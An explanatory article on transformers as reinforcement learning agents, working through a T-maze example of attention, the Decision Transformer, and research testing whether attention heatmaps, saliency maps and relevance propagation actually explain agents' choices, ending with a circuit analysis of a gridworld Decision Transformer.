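# Transformer Agents in Reinforcement Learning: What Attention Maps Reveal and How Training Is Made Cheaper

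## How a transformer acts as a reinforcement learning agent

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a computer system learns to make a series of decisions from numerical feedback, usually by trial and error. A transformer is a neural network that processes a sequence of items by passing information between them through an operation called attention. Transformers date from 2017 and first succeeded at machine translation. Researchers have since used them to make decisions in programs that play Atari games, Minecraft and chess, and in language models that act in several steps.

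Attention produces a table of numbers that can be plotted as an image, called an attention map. Many papers use these maps as evidence of what an agent took into account when it acted. Transformers also often need a lot of data, and the compute they use grows with the length of the history they process. A small maze can show how attention maps are produced and why transformers need so much data and compute.

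### A maze with one clue

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts in an environment, which returns an observation and a numerical reward after each action. In the T-Maze, a memory test that goes back to a 2001 paper by Bakker, the agent starts at one end of a corridor and finds a clue there about where the reward is. At the far end is a junction, where it must go up or down. *Benchmarking Partial Observability in Reinforcement Learning with a Suite of Memory-Improvable Domains* (2025) describes a version in which each observation is four binary digits. The first two show whether the reward is up or down, but only in the starting cell. The third is 1 in the corridor, and the fourth is 1 at the junction. The observation at the junction is the same wherever the reward is, so it doesn't help the agent choose. The T-Maze is therefore partially observable, which means that the current observation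 leaves out something the agent needs.

The agent's policy is the rule that turns what it has observed into a probability for each action. In the variant introduced in *When Do Transformers Shine in RL?* (Ni, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2023), an episode lasts T steps. The agent receives a reward of −1/(T−1) for every step on which it is behind schedule, and a reward of 1 if the last step leads to the prize. The return is the sum of these rewards. A perfect policy has a return of 1.0, while a policy that uses only the present observation has to guess at the junction and can expect 0.5 at best. A value function gives the return that an agent can expect from a given point onward if it keeps to its policy. At the junction, that value is 0.5 for an agent that guesses and 1 for an agent that remembers the clue. Many methods also discount later rewards. At a discount factor of 0.99 per step, a reward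 100 steps away counts for 0.37 of its full value.

Policy gradient methods adjust the policy network directly. After an episode they change the network's weights in proportion to

(G − b) · ∇ log π(a | h),

added up over the steps. Here π(a | h) is the probability that the policy gave to the chosen action a after the history h, and ∇ log π is the change in the weights that raises that probability fastest. G is the return from that step on, and b is a baseline, commonly the value function's estimate. Take a maze agent that still guesses, with b at 0.5. A lucky episode gives G − b = +0.5, and the update makes every action in it more likely, including all the steps along the corridor. An unlucky episode gives −0.5 and makes them all less likely. The pushes on the corridor steps cancel out only over many episodes, and Kevin Murphy's overview, *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), gives this kind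 of noise as the reason such methods can converge slowly. Value-based methods instead learn the expected return of each action and then take the action with the highest estimate, which is how Ni and colleagues trained their maze agents.

Both approaches normally train the agent online, from actions it tries itself. In offline learning, the agent learns only from a fixed set of recorded episodes and cannot try actions of its own. Behaviour cloning, the simplest way to use such a set, trains a policy to copy the recorded actions, including the bad ones.

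An agent needs memory to pass the maze, and before transformers the usual choice was a long short-term memory network (LSTM). An LSTM reads one input at a time and uses it to update a fixed-size internal state, which it carries to the next step. Learned gates control how much of the old state it keeps, how much of the new input it adds and how much of the state it outputs.

In a comparison by Ni and colleagues, transformer agents solved the maze at every length from 50 to 1,500 steps, but LSTM agents began to falter at 250 steps, where they did worse than a policy that walks to the junction and guesses. *Memo* (2025), which uses a corridor of 10,000 steps, offers the explanation that a recurrent network has to carry the learning signal back through every step between the junction and the clue, whereas attention links the two directly.

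This helps an agent remember, but is much less help in working out which early action led to a late reward. When Ni and colleagues moved the clue one step to the left of the start, the agent had to make a detour to read it, which brought a reward only at the end. Transformers did better than LSTMs when the delay was around 100 steps, but both failed at 250.

### Inside one layer

A transformer takes in a list of tokens, here one for each step in the maze. It turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and adds a second vector that encodes the token's position, because attention by itself does not depend on token order.

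Each layer multiplies every token's vector by three learned matrices, which yields the token's query, key and value. Queries and keys serve only to compute a score for each pair of tokens. The value is the content that travels, and it has nothing to do with the value function above. To score token j for token i, the layer takes the dot product of i's query and j's key (it multiplies them number by number and adds up the results) and divides by √d, where d is the length of the query. The survey by Agarwal, Abdul Rahman and colleagues (2023), *Transformers in Reinforcement Learning*, explains the division as a way to stabilise training. A function called softmax then raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total, so that the results are positive and add up to 1. These are the attention weights. The output for token i is the sum of all the values, each multiplied by its weight.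 With the queries, keys and values of the whole sequence stacked as the rows of Q, K and V, the operation is

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V.

Suppose the maze has only three cells: start, corridor and junction. Let d be 4, and let the junction's query have dot products of 4, 2 and 0 with the keys of the start, the corridor and the junction itself. Dividing by √4 gives scaled scores of 2, 1 and 0. Since e² = 7.389, e¹ = 2.718 and e⁰ = 1, the total is 11.107 and the weights are 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. Without the division, the weights would be 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016, which puts much more of the weight on the start. Let the value at the start be +1 when the clue means "up" and −1 when it means "down", and let the other two values be 0. The junction then receives +0.665 or −0.665, and later parts of the network can use the sign to choose a move.

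The same score of 2 would be far too weak in a long corridor. If the other 1,499 tokens each had a score of 0, the weight would be only 0.005, and training would have to raise the score to about 8 to bring the weight back to 0.665.

An agent must act without information from the future, but during training the network processes a whole recorded episode at once and could copy the answer from a later token. A causal mask prevents this by setting the weights on later tokens to zero. The junction comes last in the small maze, so the mask does not change its weights. For the corridor token, the mask removes the junction, and the remaining two cells' scores of 2 and 1 give weights of 0.731 and 0.269.

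Most transformers run several attention heads in parallel in each layer. Each head has its own three matrices, so one can retrieve the clue while another retrieves the last move. The layer joins the heads' outputs end to end, multiplies them by one more matrix, and adds the result to the layer's input vector. This addition, called a residual connection, helps the learning signal pass back through the network. Layer normalisation rescales each token's vector to a standard average and spread. A feed-forward layer, which is a small network with its own residual connection and normalisation, then processes each token separately. Only attention moves information between tokens. After the last layer, the network converts a token's vector into a probability for each action.

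### What the tokens can be

In the maze, each token represents one moment, so the attention weights show which past moments the model drew on at the present one. *Decision Transformer* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2021) similarly compresses the Atari screen at each step into a single token, so its attention weights can show which moments of play the model attended to, but not which parts of the screen.

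In other agents, each token represents a place, such as a patch of an image or one of the 64 squares on a chessboard. The attention weights then form a pattern over the image or board. The network needs no causal mask because all the places exist at the same time.

When a language model serves as an agent, its observations and actions are both sequences of tokens, which are pieces of text. In Murphy's scheme in *Reinforcement Learning*, only the action tokens count towards the training loss, because the model did not produce the others. A single decision can take hundreds of tokens. When Murphy trained a small language model to guess a number between 1 and 10, it used about 900 tokens per guess at first and about 500 at the end.

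### The Decision Transformer

The Decision Transformer learns offline, with no value function and no policy gradient, and it matched or beat the leading offline methods of 2021 on many of its test tasks. Chen and colleagues rewrite each recorded episode as the sequence

R̂₁, s₁, a₁, R̂₂, s₂, a₂, …, R̂_T, s_T, a_T,

where s_t is the state at step t, a_t is the action, and R̂_t is the return-to-go, the sum of the rewards from step t to the end. The network receives only the last K steps, which makes 3K tokens. On Atari, K was 30 for most games and 50 for Pong, so the sequences had 90 or 150 tokens. Returns, states and actions each have their own learned conversion into vectors, and the three tokens of one step share a vector that marks the time.

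Training is ordinary supervised learning. At the position of s_t the network predicts a_t. For discrete actions, such as joystick moves, the loss is the cross-entropy, averaged over the K steps:

L = −(1/K) Σ log π(a_t | R̂ and s up to step t, a up to step t−1).

The loss is small when the network gives high probability to the recorded actions. For continuous actions, the loss is the mean squared difference between the predicted and recorded actions.

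Without the return tokens, the transformer would perform behaviour cloning with a memory of earlier steps. If its training data came from a player who ignored the maze's clue and guessed at every junction, a cloned policy would also guess and average a return of 0.5. But in that data, every episode with the clue "up" and a return of 1 ends with a move up. A network that also receives the return-to-go can therefore learn to predict the correct turn when the return-to-go is 1, even though the player only guessed.

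In training, the return-to-go is the total reward earned in the rest of the recorded episode. When the agent acts, the user has to supply this target, for instance by choosing the best return in the data. The network produces an action, the environment returns a reward r and a new state, and the program subtracts r from the target. It repeats this until the episode ends, discarding anything older than K steps. In the maze, a target of 1 stays at 1 along the whole corridor because steps on schedule earn 0. The rule can also raise the target above what any episode can earn. In a maze of 11 steps, a wasted first step earns −0.1, and subtracting that raises the target from 1 to 1.1.

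A more serious problem is that a recorded episode may owe its high return to luck. *Reinforcement Learning* warns that policies of this kind can fail dramatically in random environments for that reason. Suppose the maze had an extra door that pays 1 one time in ten, and that the recorded player picked among the three doors at random. One in eleven of the episodes with a return of 1 would have used the extra door. A network that fitted these data perfectly would choose that door one time in eleven when given a target of 1, even though the correct door always pays.

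### Looking inside the network

An attention map displays attention weights as a grid of tokens or as shading over an image. In the small maze, the weights are 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090 whether the clue means "up" or "down", so the map shows where information could have come from but not what it was. The map also doesn't show whether the move depended on that information, because the value vector at a heavily weighted token may be close to zero. After the first layer, each position holds information from other positions, so a large weight on a corridor token in layer 3 may bring in the clue that an earlier layer copied there. Researchers have disputed for years whether attention weights explain behaviour at all.

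Ablation means overwriting part of the network and measuring the effect on performance. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review of the field, lists several possible replacements, including zeros, the component's average output and random values. If an experimenter replaces one head's output at the junction with its average over both mazes, and the return falls from 1.0 to 0.5, the agent needed that head to choose correctly. The result does not show what the head contributed. If the replacement is zeros, the fall may also be partly due to giving later layers an input they never received in training. An unchanged return would not prove the head irrelevant, since another head may carry a copy of the clue.

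Activation patching is a more specific method, which *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes as overwriting some internal values during one run with values saved from a run on a different input. In an example from *PatchLens* (2026), a language model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The Colosseum prompt is then run again with the internal value at one layer and position taken from the Eiffel Tower run. If the answer moves towards "Paris", changing that value was enough to cause the shift in this context. In the maze version, the agent is given the clue "down", but one head's output is replaced with its output from a run with the clue "up", to see whether the agent now turns up.

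If patching a site leaves the agent's answer unchanged, that site may still carry relevant information, although *PatchLens* concludes that the information sat elsewhere in the network. For example, if the agent turns upward only when two heads both signal "up", patching that signal into either head alone changes nothing, though both heads carry the clue. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (2026) works out how much patching one site at a time can miss. In an idealised case, where the output is a cubic function of the patched sites, the method cannot detect 30.0% of the function's dimensions with two sites and 71.4% with five. These shares match the proportion of terms in a cubic function that mix variables, which is three of ten (xy, x²y and xy²) with two variables and 40 of 56 with five. A positive result is much firmer evidence, but it too holds only for the kind of input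 pair that the experimenter chose.

A probe is a small model, often a linear one, trained to read a fact from a network's internal values. If a probe can recover the clue from the values at the junction, those values still encode the clue after the corridor, though the policy may not use it. If the probe fails, the clue may still be present in a form too complicated for the probe to extract.

### What a shortcut can save

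When a paper calls an agent cheaper, it may mean any of four costs, and they do not move together.

An agent is sample-efficient if it needs few environment steps, which are actions tried out in the game or the world. The Decision Transformer took no new steps on Atari. It learned from 500,000 of the 50 million steps that an earlier agent had recorded, which saves steps only if such a record already exists. Transformers can be sample-inefficient when they learn online. Ni and colleagues tested agents on simulated robots with either their positions or their velocities hidden, tasks that require only a short memory. In most of these tasks, the transformer agents needed more experience than the LSTM agents. Training can also be unstable.

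The learner's computation is the arithmetic done in training. Each attention head scores every pair of tokens, so a sequence of n tokens requires n² scores, and the computation for attention grows with the square of the sequence length. The Decision Transformer's 90 tokens require 8,100 scores per head in each layer, and doubling the length to 180 tokens raises that to 32,400. The causal mask makes almost half of these scores unnecessary, but the growth is still quadratic.

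Time per action matters once the agent is running, especially in a robot or a fast game. A transformer can store the keys and values of past tokens, so at each step it computes only the newest query and compares it with the stored keys. *Reinforcement Learning* notes that the work at step t still grows in proportion to t, and the work for a whole episode grows with the square of its length. The memory needed for the stored keys and values also grows in proportion to the length of the history. An LSTM needs the same time and memory at step 1,500 as at step 1. Newer recurrent networks such as Mamba and xLSTM keep that advantage and also train quickly on recorded sequences, though Murphy judges them less accurate than transformers.

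A fixed window of K steps limits both computing time and memory, but with K = 30, an agent in a 1,500-step maze would reach the junction long after the clue had left the window, and would have to guess. Other shortcuts reduce computation at one stage but add it at another. For example, training a small network to copy a large transformer makes each action faster but requires extra computation during training.

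## Attention heatmaps and the tests of whether they explain behaviour

A transformer computes its attention weights every time it runs, so plotting them takes almost no extra computation. Researchers have offered such plots as explanations of how agents patrol in teams, navigate or play Atari games. Few changed the weights, or the objects the weights fell on, to see whether the agent would act differently. Most of the careful tests were done on other kinds of network, and it is uncertain how far their results apply to transformers.

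### Agents explained by their heatmaps

In 2021 Yoshinari Motokawa and Toshiharu Sugawara introduced the multi-agent transformer deep Q-network (MAT-DQN) for a cooperative patrolling task. MAT-DQN adds a transformer encoder to a deep Q-network, a value-based agent, to process the observation first. Each agent learns separately. The heatmaps plot the encoder's attention weights over the agent's input, and Motokawa and Sugawara interpret the bright areas as the information behind its cooperative behaviour. Agarwal and colleagues go further in their survey, writing that such maps allow "a clear interpretation of the policy".

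The MAT-DQN agents coordinated better than agents with an ordinary deep Q-network. This supports the architecture, but it doesn't show that the bright areas had anything to do with the agents' choices. In *Distributed Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robust Coordination against Noise*, Motokawa and Sugawara (2022) varied the noise and the other agents and drew heatmaps of the result. A map that changes with the noise shows that attention responds to noise, but they did not alter the attention weights to test whether attention affects the agents' choices. They also left unexplained one focus that stayed constant. *Interpretability for Conditional Coordinated Behavior in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Motokawa and Sugawara, 2023) presents their next design, which reuses a vector representing conditions such as the agents' global positions. This is meant to make coordination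 that depends on those conditions easier to interpret.

A single map also doesn't show which action the highlighted area relates to. *Action Q-Transformer* (2023) addresses this by giving a transformer decoder a separate query for each action, so that an Atari agent produces a map for each one. A viewer can then compare the map for "left" with the map for "right". The agent scored as well as its baseline or better.

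Other maps cover time. Attention-augmented memory, a 2022 navigation agent by Qu, Miwa and Domae, combines the current observation with a memory of earlier ones. Agarwal and colleagues, who discuss it alongside transformers, say it displays both what the agent observes now and where in its memory it directs attention. They report no experiment testing whether the agent takes another route when a heavily weighted memory is deleted.

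*Attention or memory?* (2020) studies an agent with several attention heads over a sliding window of past observations. The agent plays a T-maze in which the location of the last reward is the best guide to the next one. The attention maps showed it focusing on task-relevant information throughout the walk, not only at the junction. To test whether the memory of the reward was enough by itself, the experimenters replaced all the other observations with random ones. They concluded that this memory does drive the choice, but that the agent needs a more general memory of the maze to behave efficiently. When the agent took so long that the reward dropped out of the window, it turned left or right at random.

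Neurosymbolic transformers avoid some of the guesswork by replacing learned attention with a short program. In *Neurosymbolic Transformers for Multi-Agent Communication* (2020), Inala and colleagues studied teams of agents that had to reach their goals while exchanging few messages. They first trained an ordinary transformer, in which the attention weights determined whose messages an agent used. They then searched for a program that picked roughly the same senders, and retrained the rest of the network to work with the program's choices. A rule in such a program might select the nearest agent within a certain distance. Agarwal and colleagues list decision trees, rule lists and state machines as other forms the program can take.

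With such a program, an agent that the rule leaves out cannot influence the decision through that layer. A heatmap of learned weights can't guarantee this, because softmax gives every visible token a weight above zero. Performance after the swap also tests the rule. If the team still does well, the rule's choice of senders was good enough for the task. But the program explains only which messages are selected, not how a neural network then turns them into an action.

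### A large weight with a small effect

The three-cell maze from the background shows how a heatmap of learned weights can mislead. Suppose that the junction's attention weights belong to the second layer of a network, and that the first layer has already copied the clue from the start into the corridor token. Let each value vector have two numbers, one that counts towards "up" and one that counts towards "down". With the clue "down", the sum could look like this:

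| Token | Attention weight | Value vector (up, down) | Weight × value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.665 | (0.1, 0) | (0.067, 0) |
| Corridor | 0.245 | (0, 2) | (0, 0.490) |
| Junction | 0.090 | (3, 0) | (0.270, 0) |
| Output | | | (0.337, 0.490) |

The agent turns down because "down" has 0.490 and "up" has 0.337. The start has two thirds of the attention but supplies only 8% of what arrives at the junction. If an experimenter deletes the start's contribution, "down" is still ahead, by 0.490 to 0.270. Deleting the corridor's contribution instead leaves "up" with 0.337 and "down" with 0, so the agent turns up.

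The clue came from the start but passed through the corridor token, and the large attention weight on the start played almost no role in transmitting it. Someone who saw only the weights would probably conclude that the agent looked back at the clue.

### "Attention is not Explanation" and the reply

An explanation is faithful if it matches what caused the network's output. Researchers in natural language processing tested whether attention is faithful several years before most of the agent papers appeared. In *Attention is not Explanation* (2019), Sarthak Jain and Byron Wallace trained networks to classify texts, answer questions and judge whether one sentence follows from another. Most of their results concern LSTMs that read the text in both directions, with one attention layer on top.

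"Attention is not Explanation" compared attention weights with two other measures of a word's importance: the gradient, which gives the effect of a tiny change in the word's vector on the output, and the change in the output when the word was left out. The correlations were generally weak. The paper also randomly shuffled the attention weights among the words while keeping everything else the same, and in many cases the prediction barely changed.

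In their most quoted experiment, Jain and Wallace looked for the attention weights for each text that differed most from the original ones while keeping the prediction almost the same (within 0.01 on the classification tasks). They often found very different weights that met this condition. In a negative film review, for example, the emphasis could move from "waste" to words such as "was" with almost no change in the prediction. They argued that if two very different attention maps give the same prediction, neither can be presented as the reason for it.

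This can happen because an LSTM's state at each word already contains information about the neighbouring words, so attention may collect much the same content from many positions. The same may well happen in the later layers of transformers, since every layer mixes information between tokens, but neither this paper nor the reply to it tested a transformer.

Sarah Wiegreffe and Yuval Pinter replied the same year in *Attention is not not Explanation*. They objected that Jain and Wallace had invented new weights for each text separately. No trained network had produced those weights, so they did not show that a different way of attending could work in general. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that a decision may have more than one adequate explanation. Much of the disagreement depends on what a critic means by "explanation".

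Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed four tests. First, they fixed all the attention weights at the same value. On some datasets the network did as well as before, so it did not need learned attention weights there, and those datasets could not show whether attention explains its predictions. Second, they retrained the network with different random seeds to see how much the weights vary by chance. Third, they trained whole networks to imitate the original predictions while making their attention weights as different as possible from the original ones. Finally, they gave the weights from each network to a simpler model that processed each word separately, without information from its neighbours. The original weights helped this model more than the imitating networks' weights did, so they held some information about which words mattered.

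The reply defends attention as a source of clues, and I think its uniform baseline is the most useful part for agents. Researchers could set all the attention weights to equal values and play the game again, which takes little compute once the agent is trained. If the return stays the same, there is no need to interpret the heatmap. The reply does not justify inferring a cause from any particular map. Agarwal and colleagues are enthusiastic about heatmaps, but they also report that attention weights often highlight less meaningful tokens and that looking at the weights alone leaves out most of the network's other computations.

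### Saliency maps

Many maps of "attention" in reinforcement learning are saliency maps, which researchers can calculate for almost any trained network without using attention weights. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Beylier, Selder and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes gradient methods, which calculate how sensitive the output is to each pixel; perturbation methods, which alter pixels and record how the output changes; and relevance propagation, which passes the output score back through the network.

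An edge detector that knew nothing about a game would still pick out the ball and the paddle, so a heatmap that highlights them does not by itself show what an agent has learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Julius Adebayo and colleagues introduced two tests for this problem. In the first, they replaced an image classifier's trained weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down, redrawing the map each time. If the map reflects what the network has learned, it should change substantially. In the second, they trained a network on images with shuffled labels, which it could only memorise, and compared its maps with those of a properly trained network.

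Plain gradients passed both tests, and so did Grad-CAM, a method that weights the feature maps of a convolutional layer by their gradients. Guided backpropagation, which was popular for its crisp images, failed because its maps hardly changed when the upper layers of the network were random. The tests mostly used convolutional networks, which scan an image with small filters, and none of the networks played a game. Even a map that passes can mislead about why the network chose as it did, since depending on the learned weights does not make a map a correct explanation.

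In *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (2020), Akanksha Atrey, Kaleigh Clary and David Jensen examined whether saliency maps explain the behaviour of agents playing Atari games. They first collected claims that earlier papers had based on saliency maps. According to a summary by Beylier and colleagues, only 7% of these claims had been verified experimentally. Atrey's team then tested three typical claims, using versions of Breakout and Amidar in which an experimenter can move objects and edit the score. Their agents were convolutional networks trained with a policy gradient method.

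In Breakout the player knocks bricks out of a wall with a ball, and good players open a tunnel so that the ball bounces around behind the wall. Saliency maps often highlight the tunnel, which has led people to say that the agent aims for it. Atrey and colleagues tested this by mirroring the wall so that the tunnel appeared on the other side. If the agent had a general notion of a tunnel, the highlighted area should have moved with it, but the saliency pattern and its strength did not carry over symmetrically.

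For Amidar, a maze game with enemies, the maps highlighted the score display, which suggested that the agent used the score to guide its play. The experimenters held the displayed number fixed, made it run backwards, reset it from time to time or varied it at random. These changes affected how much reward the agent collected, but the size of the effect was only weakly related to the change in the score's saliency, so the map was a poor guide to the score's influence on the agent. They also tested whether enemies become more salient as they approach the player, and found little relationship between saliency and distance.

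The experiments show that an intuitive reading of a saliency map can fail when someone moves the object in question. They covered only two games and one type of agent, so they do not prove that saliency maps are always wrong. The paper's title suggests a reasonable use for the maps, which is to find hypotheses to test by experiment.

### Relevance propagation as a repair

The usual form of relevance propagation starts with the score of the chosen output and divides it among the neurons of the layer below, then repeats this down to the input. Beylier and colleagues give the general rule as

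R_i = Σ_j (q_ij / Σ_i′ q_i′j) R_j,

where R_j is the relevance of neuron j and q_ij measures how much neuron i contributed to it. A neuron with a relevance of 1 and two inputs that contributed 3 and 1 would pass down 0.75 and 0.25. The total stays the same from layer to layer.

Hila Chefer, Shir Gur and Lior Wolf adapted the idea to transformers in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (2021). For every attention head they combine two tables: the relevance R that reaches each attention weight, and the gradient ∇A, which states how much the chosen output would change if that weight grew slightly. They multiply the tables entry by entry, set negative results to zero and average over the heads. They then add the identity matrix I, because the residual connection also carries each token straight through the layer:

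Ā = I + average over heads of (∇A ⊙ R)⁺.

Multiplying the Ā tables of successive layers traces relevance from the output back to the input tokens.

A simpler version by the same group uses the attention weight itself in place of R, so it is easy to try on the maze. If the output is "down" minus "up", its gradient with respect to each weight is the second number of the value vector minus the first: −0.1 for the start, 2 for the corridor and −3 for the junction. Multiplied by the weights, these become −0.067, 0.490 and −0.270, and only the corridor's 0.490 is kept because the others are negative. If the corridor token drew on the start with a relevance of 0.8 in the first layer, the start receives 0.490 × 0.8 = 0.392. The result shows that the clue arrived through the corridor token, which could not be seen from the raw weights of the second layer.

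The finished map also omits the junction token's push towards "up". That push had a strength of 0.270, and a somewhat larger one would have reversed the decision. The gradient describes the effect of tiny changes around one input, so it cannot establish what the agent would do if the clue were absent, or if a ball or an enemy stood elsewhere.

Chefer and colleagues tested their maps on image classifiers and language models, partly by deleting pixels or words in order of relevance and recording how fast accuracy fell. Their maps did better than raw attention on such tests. Agents pose a further problem because changing one action alters everything the agent observes afterwards. In 2023, Agarwal and colleagues described Chefer's method only as promising for reinforcement learning. Researchers have tested transformer agents directly by removing attention heads from a Minecraft agent and a single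 attention entry from a chess network, then observing what changed.

### Sharper pictures

Some recent work has tried to improve the maps. In *Pay Attention to What and Where?*, Pham and Cangelosi (2025) explain that an attention map over convolutional features can be in the wrong place. Suppose a layer scans a screen 84 pixels wide with an 8-pixel window that moves 4 pixels at a time, giving 20 positions. To draw the map, a program stretches the 20 values back over 84 pixels, so each gets a strip 4.2 pixels wide. The last window starts at pixel 76, but its strip starts at 79.8. Each further layer of overlapping windows can add to the error, and the overlap can also make one object light up in several places.

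Pham and Cangelosi's interpretable feature extractor uses non-overlapping windows, for which the displacement formula gives exactly zero. A small network with a softmax assigns each location a weight, and the weighted features pass to ordinary convolutional layers. The network uses attention but isn't a transformer. Pham and Cangelosi trained it on 57 Atari games for 50 million frames each and compared it with a version that used overlapping windows. Scores were similar. The non-overlapping version averaged 944% of the human level by one measure and 157% by the other, against 955% and 146% for the overlapping version. (The paper labels the larger figures as medians and the smaller as means, which looks like a swap, since a few games with enormous scores usually pull the mean up.) With the non-overlapping stage alone, the averages fell to 896% and 134%.

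The masks line up with the ball, the cars and the enemies more neatly than those of an earlier agent with four attention heads. Pham and Cangelosi judged this by eye, and they acknowledge that interpretability has no standard benchmark. They did not move or hide a highlighted object to see whether the agent acted differently. Their design makes it easier to tell where an attention weight lies, which any interpretation of the map requires, but it does not show how much the weight affects the agent's behaviour.

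Pandev (2025), in *Interpretable Learning Dynamics in Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, trained five agents on CoinRun, a platform game, for a million steps each and drew Grad-CAM and relevance maps at five points during training. Only one agent, Transformer-RND, contains a transformer, which has four layers of eight heads on top of a convolutional network. This agent also receives an extra reward for reaching unfamiliar states. The Grad-CAM maps covered 35.2% of the image for Transformer-RND, 37.6% for a different curiosity-driven agent, 33.0% for an agent with the same kind of extra reward but no transformer, 31.5% for a standard policy gradient agent and 28.1% for a deep Q-network.

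Pandev credits the transformer with better attention and abstraction, but a gap of 2.2 percentage points in one environment is weak support for that claim, and the paper gives no spread over repeated training runs. Wide coverage is not clearly an advantage, since Pandev praises the agent with the widest maps for gradually focusing on platform edges and collectibles. The heatmaps do not show the transformer's 32 attention heads, because Grad-CAM works from the convolutional layers. Without an intervention, the figures describe how the maps differ but cannot explain why one agent played better.

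### Maps that face a behavioural test

Another way to test a map is to hide the areas it gives little weight. *Deriving Decision-Relevant Visual Features from Human Gameplay for Reinforcement Learning* (Krauss and Yairi, 2025) trains a convolutional network on recordings of people playing six Atari games. This network produces a mask over the encoded screen, and a second network predicts the player's action. During training, the features outside the mask are partly overwritten with features from another, randomly chosen moment of play, so the mask has to keep whatever the prediction needs. A separate setting limits how much it can keep.

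The pair then trained reinforcement learning agents that received only the masked features. With an average of 16% of the mask active, these agents reached a relative score of 1.10, where 1 is the score of agents that received all the features. The difference could easily be chance (p = 0.238). Agents trained with the mask inverted, or with a mask from a model of human gaze, did significantly worse. The selected areas are therefore sufficient for playing well. This does not show that an agent with the full screen relies on the same areas, because the masked agents learned with the mask in place.

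Beylier and colleagues tested agents that had learned from the full picture. They applied relevance propagation to feedforward networks, none of them transformers. Instead of inspecting single frames, they added up the relevance on each object, such as the ball, paddle or bricks, in 50 fixed frames and tracked the totals through training. Because the frames stayed the same, any change in the totals had to come from the network's weights.

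Four learning algorithms were used to train agents with identical network architectures to play Breakout. DQN and QR-DQN are value-based and learn from a store of past experience, while A2C and PPO adjust the policy directly. Early in training, relevance shifted from the bricks and the score to the ball and the paddle in all four, before their play noticeably improved. It later shifted back to the bricks in DQN and QR-DQN, where they ended up with about 60% of the relevance, compared with about 20% in A2C and PPO. QR-DQN scored about as well as A2C and PPO, around 400 points, so the score alone would not have revealed this difference.

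Beylier and colleagues then changed the colour of the bricks. The value-based agents, DQN and QR-DQN, lost nearly all their reward at some points during training, while A2C and PPO performed about as well as before. Recolouring the score display and the wall above, which altered a similar number of pixels, had no measurable effect on any of the agents. This control rules out that the value-based agents fail whenever the screen looks unfamiliar. The main results also held with three other kinds of saliency map.

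This is the best evidence here that a map can predict a weakness, but it rests on two pairs of algorithms that differ in much more than their maps. The researchers attribute part of the attention on bricks to the store of past experience, which could also make an agent fragile through some other mechanism. Comparing agents that were trained with the same algorithm but differ in how much relevance they place on the bricks would separate the two explanations.

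Their second experiment used a version of Pong with an extra ball. In one variant the extra ball earned no reward, yet the agents' attention maps still showed some relevance on it. When 20 trained agents had to choose between the balls in 100 trials each, they sometimes went for the unrewarded one, and swapping the colours did not change their preferences. In another variant the extra ball did earn a reward, and the agents attended to it most and played it most. That result was predictable from the reward alone. The first variant is more interesting because the map pointed to a habit that the reward did not encourage.

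The third experiment simulated a human arm pressing one of four buttons according to the colour of a screen. The maps gave more weight to the sense of the arm's position than to vision, which suggested that the agents had memorised where the buttons were. Beylier and colleagues then trained new agents with buttons that shifted by 10 cm at random. These agents gave the buttons significantly more relevance (p = 0.009) but performed far worse, scoring −4.5 compared with 76.4. The result fits the idea that the original agents had memorised the positions, but it comes from agents trained with moving buttons. Shifting the buttons for the agents trained with fixed ones would have tested that idea directly.

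## Circuit analysis of a Decision Transformer in a gridworld

A saliency map can indicate which parts of the screen an agent depends on, but not how the network uses them to choose a move. In early 2023, Joseph Bloom tried to work that out for a Decision Transformer small enough to analyse part by part. This kind of work, called mechanistic interpretability, explains a network's behaviour through the calculations of its individual parts. A circuit is a group of parts that together do one identifiable job.

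Bloom used MiniGrid, a Python package of simple games on a grid of squares. The agent receives a 7-by-7 view of the squares around and ahead of it and can turn left, turn right or move forward. Some games add other actions, such as picking up a key.

### A one-layer model and its return-to-go

In the first game, Dynamic Obstacles, the agent has to reach a green goal square while balls move about at random. Reaching the goal earns a reward of up to 1, less if the agent is slow. Hitting a ball or a wall gives a reward of -1 and ends the episode. For *Decision Transformer Interpretability* (2023), Bloom first trained an agent with PPO, a policy gradient method, and kept the episodes it produced while learning, which included both good and bad play.

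Bloom analysed a one-layer Decision Transformer with two attention heads and a context of one time step. The model receives the return-to-go and the state, and it predicts the action at the state token's position. The return-to-go can therefore affect the action only if an attention head carries its information to that position.

The model had learned three ways of playing. With a target of 0.9, it went to the goal and avoided the balls. With a target of 0, it avoided both the goal and the balls until time ran out. With a target of −1, it still avoided the goal but no longer avoided the balls. It kept away from walls at every target, although walking into one would also have produced the −1. Targets in between worked less well. When Bloom asked for 0.3, the agent tended to earn closer to 0.8, probably because the recordings contained few low positive returns.

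### Splitting an action's score

Before the softmax, the network gives every action a score. Bloom had removed layer normalisation from the model, so each score is a plain sum of contributions that can be read off one by one. This is direct attribution. Adding the same number to all the scores leaves the probabilities unchanged, so Bloom looked at differences between scores, mostly this one:

score(forward) − score(right) = state token + head 0 + head 1 + feed-forward layer.

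The state token's share depends on how MiniGrid describes a square, which is with one number for the type of object and another for its colour. Bloom fed these numbers in as they were. For the square directly ahead, the model had learned a weight of 0.27 on the object number and −0.742 on the colour number, which gives the following contributions:

| Square ahead | Object number | Colour number | Push towards "forward" over "right" |
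|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 1 | 0 | 0.27 |
| Wall | 2 | 5 | −3.17 |
| Ball | 6 | 2 | 0.14 |
| Goal | 8 | 1 | 1.42 |

The state token alone is enough to stop the agent at a wall and move it into the goal, but it barely pushes the agent toward or away from a ball. The number that encodes a ball is three quarters of the number that encodes a goal. Early versions of the model avoided the goal as well as the balls, until Bloom trained them more often on the last steps of episodes. Other squares in the agent's view also contribute, in ways Bloom could only partly interpret.

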